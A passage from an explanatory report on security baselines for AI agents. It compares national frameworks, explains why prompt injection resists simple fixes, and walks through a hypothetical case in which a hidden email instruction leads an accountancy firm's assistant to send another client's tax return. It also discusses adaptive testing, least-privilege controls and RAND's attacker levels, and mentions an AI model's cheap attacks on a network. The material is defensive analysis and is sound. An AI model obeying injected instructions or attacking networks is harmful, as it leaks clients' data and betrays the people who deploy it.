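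| NIST's Cyber AI Profile | Voluntary | Outcome-based | No | One preliminary draft, December 2025 |
| NIST's control overlays | Voluntary | Prescriptive | Not settled | Concept paper, August 2025; one outline, January 2026 |
| *AI Data Security* | Voluntary | Recommended practices, some of them technical | No | May 2025 |
| Singapore's guidelines | Voluntary | Principles, with a practical guide | No | October 2024, with a draft addendum in 2025 |
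| Five Eyes guidance on agents | Voluntary | Recommended practices | No | May 2026 |

Unlike Cyber Essentials, which is updated annually, none of these documents has a fixed timetable for revision. Advice on agents has appeared much faster than NIST's overlays, partly because advice is easier to write. A control used in an assessment has to be precise enough for two assessors to reach the same answer, and that takes time. For now, a firm with AI agents has plenty of recent advice but hardly any controls that a customer could check the firm against.

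### Why prompt injection has no simple fix

The NCSC published its clearest account of the problem, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, on 8 December 2025, the day ETSI adopted its standard. In it, David C, the agency's technical director for platforms research, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older flaw that developers know how to fix.

In SQL injection, a badly written website passes a visitor's text to the database, which runs it as a command. The remedy is a parameterised query, in which the programmer writes the command in advance and marks a gap for the visitor's text. The database never treats the text in that gap as a command.

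Nothing in the way a language model works separates instructions from material to read. Suppose a recruiter asks a model to score CVs, and one applicant's CV contains a hidden sentence telling the model to approve the candidate. The model receives the recruiter's request and the CV as a single stream of text and predicts what should come next.

Developers can train a model to prioritise its owner's instructions, label outside text as data, or try to detect attacks. David C thinks some of these measures make an attack harder, but that prompt injection may never be fully fixed in the way SQL injection was. He is especially wary of filters that block known phrases. He suggests that a task may not suit a language model if the organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk.

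His argument is about how current models work, so a different design might one day keep instructions and data apart. It also leaves open how often attacks succeed. Careful training might make success rare, but that is weak protection against an attacker who can keep trying.

Even a complete fix for a security flaw can take decades to spread. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, more than ten years after researchers first described them. David C says websites now rarely have the flaw, yet the FBI still includes it among the weaknesses that ARTEX users exploited in 2026. Developers are adding language models to many applications, and David C fears a similar wave of breaches if they don't design for prompt injection from the start.

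### What an assessor would see

Suppose the accountancy firm with 120 staff buys an AI assistant that reads incoming email, looks up clients' records and sends replies. A criminal sends the firm an email with a hidden instruction to attach another client's tax return to the reply. The firm wants to show that it meets the ETSI standard.

The standard mentions indirect prompt injection in its introduction but in none of its 72 provisions. Several of the provisions apply to it, but the assessor has to work out which ones.

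| What the standard requires | Evidence that might satisfy an assessor | What the evidence could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Design the system to withstand hostile inputs | A design document that describes a filter | Wording that the filter doesn't recognise |
| Grant only the permissions the system needs, and assess their risks | A list of permissions with a reason for each | Permissions that are dangerous in combination |
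| Test before deployment | A report with a date and a pass mark | Attacks that the tester didn't try |
| Log system and user actions | A sample of the logs | Whether anyone looks at them |
| Keep and test a plan for incidents | The plan, and notes from a rehearsal | Harm that nobody can undo, such as a tax return already sent |

The first requirement is the hardest to judge. If "withstand" means that no attack ever succeeds, no system built on a language model can meet the requirement on the NCSC's account. The standard itself accepts that AI systems will carry a higher risk even with controls in place. An assessor will probably have to read the requirement as "has taken reasonable precautions" and judge those precautions mostly from documents.

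The firm's real mistake is in the second row. The assistant needs to read email, see records and send replies, so each permission passes on its own, but together they let a stranger who controls the assistant obtain any client's records. The assessor asked whether the assistant needs the access but not who can influence how it uses that access, which matters just as much.

The standard requires a risk assessment, and a good one would reveal this, but only if the assessor considered the permissions together. A form with one line per permission makes that less likely.

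### Why a pass may not last

Even a clean test report, which looks like the strongest evidence in the file, can't rule out a low rate of successful attacks. Suppose the tester sent the assistant 500 emails containing known attacks, and none worked. If the true success rate for such emails were 0.6%, the assistant would still pass about 5% of the time (0.994 to the power of 500), so the test can't rule out a rate of, say, 0.5%. At that rate, a criminal who sent 1,000 emails of the same kind would have a better than 99% chance of at least one success.

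Those figures apply if criminals use the same kinds of attack as the tester, but an adaptive attacker looks for ones that work better. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found that defences which had passed fixed tests often failed against attackers who adapted to them.

This is a bigger problem for AI systems than for most items on an ordinary list, because the same email can fail as an attack one day and succeed the next. Cheah (2026), in *Understand How AI Systems Can Be Attacked, and Defend Them*, argues that security teams can offer only statistical assurance about such systems, with a lot of uncertainty.

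The system may also change after the test. Megas and colleagues point out that even small changes to an AI system can introduce risks that nobody can predict without testing the changed system. If the assistant's supplier switches to a new model in April, a test from March was run on a product the firm no longer uses. The ETSI standard requires the firm to tell its users before it updates a model. It should also require the developer to test a major update as if it were a new version, which it currently only recommends.

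A baseline could also require adaptive tests, in which testers learn how the defence works, revise their attacks after each failure, and report how much effort they needed to succeed. A report that two skilled testers got through on the third day is more useful to a buyer than a pass mark, though harder to summarise on a certificate. NIST's draft mentions red teaming of AI systems, but under an outcome to which it assigns only priority 3 for securing those systems. That seems too low, because their defences are so hard to judge in any other way.

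Few small firms could afford such tests. It would be cheaper for the assistant's developer to commission them once and share the results with every customer, which the ETSI standard recommends but doesn't require. Each firm would then mainly need to check what its own copy of the assistant can access.

### Controls that work after the model has been fooled

Some items on the lists don't depend on the model recognising an attack. David C advises designers to concentrate on these, using ordinary software to limit what the system can do. He recommends that when a model processes someone's information, its privileges should drop to that person's level, a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista.

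The accountancy firm could apply this *least privilege* rule by dividing the work:

1. The model reads the email but has no access to client records and can't send anything. It only fills in a short form, such as "request for a copy of last year's return".
2. Ordinary software checks who sent the email. It uses the login or verified address, not what the message claims.
3. The same software fetches that client's record and no other.
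4. It sends the document only to the address the firm already holds for that client.

A hidden instruction can still make the model fill in the form wrongly, but the worst result is probably that a client gets their own tax return without asking for it. A criminal who has taken over a client's mailbox could still get that client's records, but if the firm has 2,000 clients, one successful attack now exposes one set of records instead of 2,000.

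The drawback is that the assistant can no longer handle unusual requests that don't fit the form, so a person has to. Handling such requests is probably the main reason firms give agents broad access.

*Isolation* limits the damage if an agent runs hostile code or misuses a tool. An agent in a sandbox with no route to the rest of the network can spoil its own work but can't reach the payroll server. The ETSI standard requires separate environments for developing and tuning models, but has no equally explicit rule for deployed agents. NCSC's August advice helps fill that gap. Isolation also has limits. An assistant that answers email must be able to send messages, and an attacker may be able to exploit that ability.

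Logging helps because attackers usually need several attempts. If an agent suddenly tries to open records it isn't allowed to see, the log records the refused requests, which David C suggests treating as an early warning. If an attacker needs 200 attempts and each failure has a 2% chance of prompting an investigation, the firm has about a 98% chance of noticing before the attack succeeds.

But if the assistant is a commercial product, the attacker can buy a copy and practise on it, and the firm's logs would show nothing until the finished attack arrived. Logs would still help the firm find out which records it had lost, and they work best alongside limits on how many records an attack can expose.

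These three controls also suit a checklist better than "withstand hostile inputs" does. An assessor can read the permissions and confirm that the software handling strangers' emails can't open client records. This check has a yes-or-no answer, which stays the same when the supplier changes the model, as long as nobody changes the permissions. A baseline for AI systems could therefore keep firm, testable rules for the ordinary software around the model and include repeated adaptive tests of the model itself.

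### Grading requirements by the attacker

The national baselines rarely specify how capable an attacker defences should be able to stop. RAND, an American research organisation, did so in *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024). Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and someone who steals them can run the model without its owner's safeguards. RAND identified 38 ways an attacker might steal the weights and proposed five levels of security against them.

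| Security level | Attackers it should probably stop | Resources RAND has in mind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One capable person for several days, with up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for an opportunity | One capable person for several weeks, with up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals for several months, with up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hacking organisations, in their standard operations | 100 specialists for a year, with up to $10 million |
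| 5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists for years, with up to $1 billion |

The requirements get stricter at each level. RAND's main recommendations include keeping the weights on a few closely monitored systems, letting fewer people access them, and hiring outside red teams that imitate the relevant attackers. Such red-teaming is close to the adaptive testing that the national baselines leave out. RAND thought AI companies couldn't yet reach level 5 and would probably need help from national security agencies to do so.

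RAND's levels cover the theft of model weights, so they don't help the accountancy firm protect its email assistant. The firm probably rents its model and has no weights to steal. But a general baseline would also be better if it described the attackers a system should stop. If a customer knows only that a system "conforms to the standard", they can't tell which attackers it can resist. A red team could test the more specific claim that it "should stop a professional with several weeks to spend".

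RAND's scheme also makes disagreements easier to settle. Someone who thinks a baseline is good enough may be picturing an amateur attacker, while a critic has a foreign intelligence service in mind, and under the scheme they could both be right about the same system.

AI attackers make the levels harder to use, because RAND describes attackers by their people, time and money. GPT-6.2 Astra's attacks on the Zero Energy network cost a median of $168. On cost alone, these attacks belong in the lowest category, amateurs, even though the network was well designed.

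The budget figures are a way of describing skill, so the model should be compared with the people who could have done the same thing. Without that comparison, we can't say which category the model belongs in. AISI or a similar body could make this comparison by paying human teams to attack the same network.

A company should be careful about choosing a RAND security level based on the kind of criminal it expects. One that prepared for a lone professional in 2024 may now face the same person with an AI agent that does the work of a team. The requirements for level 3 might not need to change much, but more companies might need to meet them.
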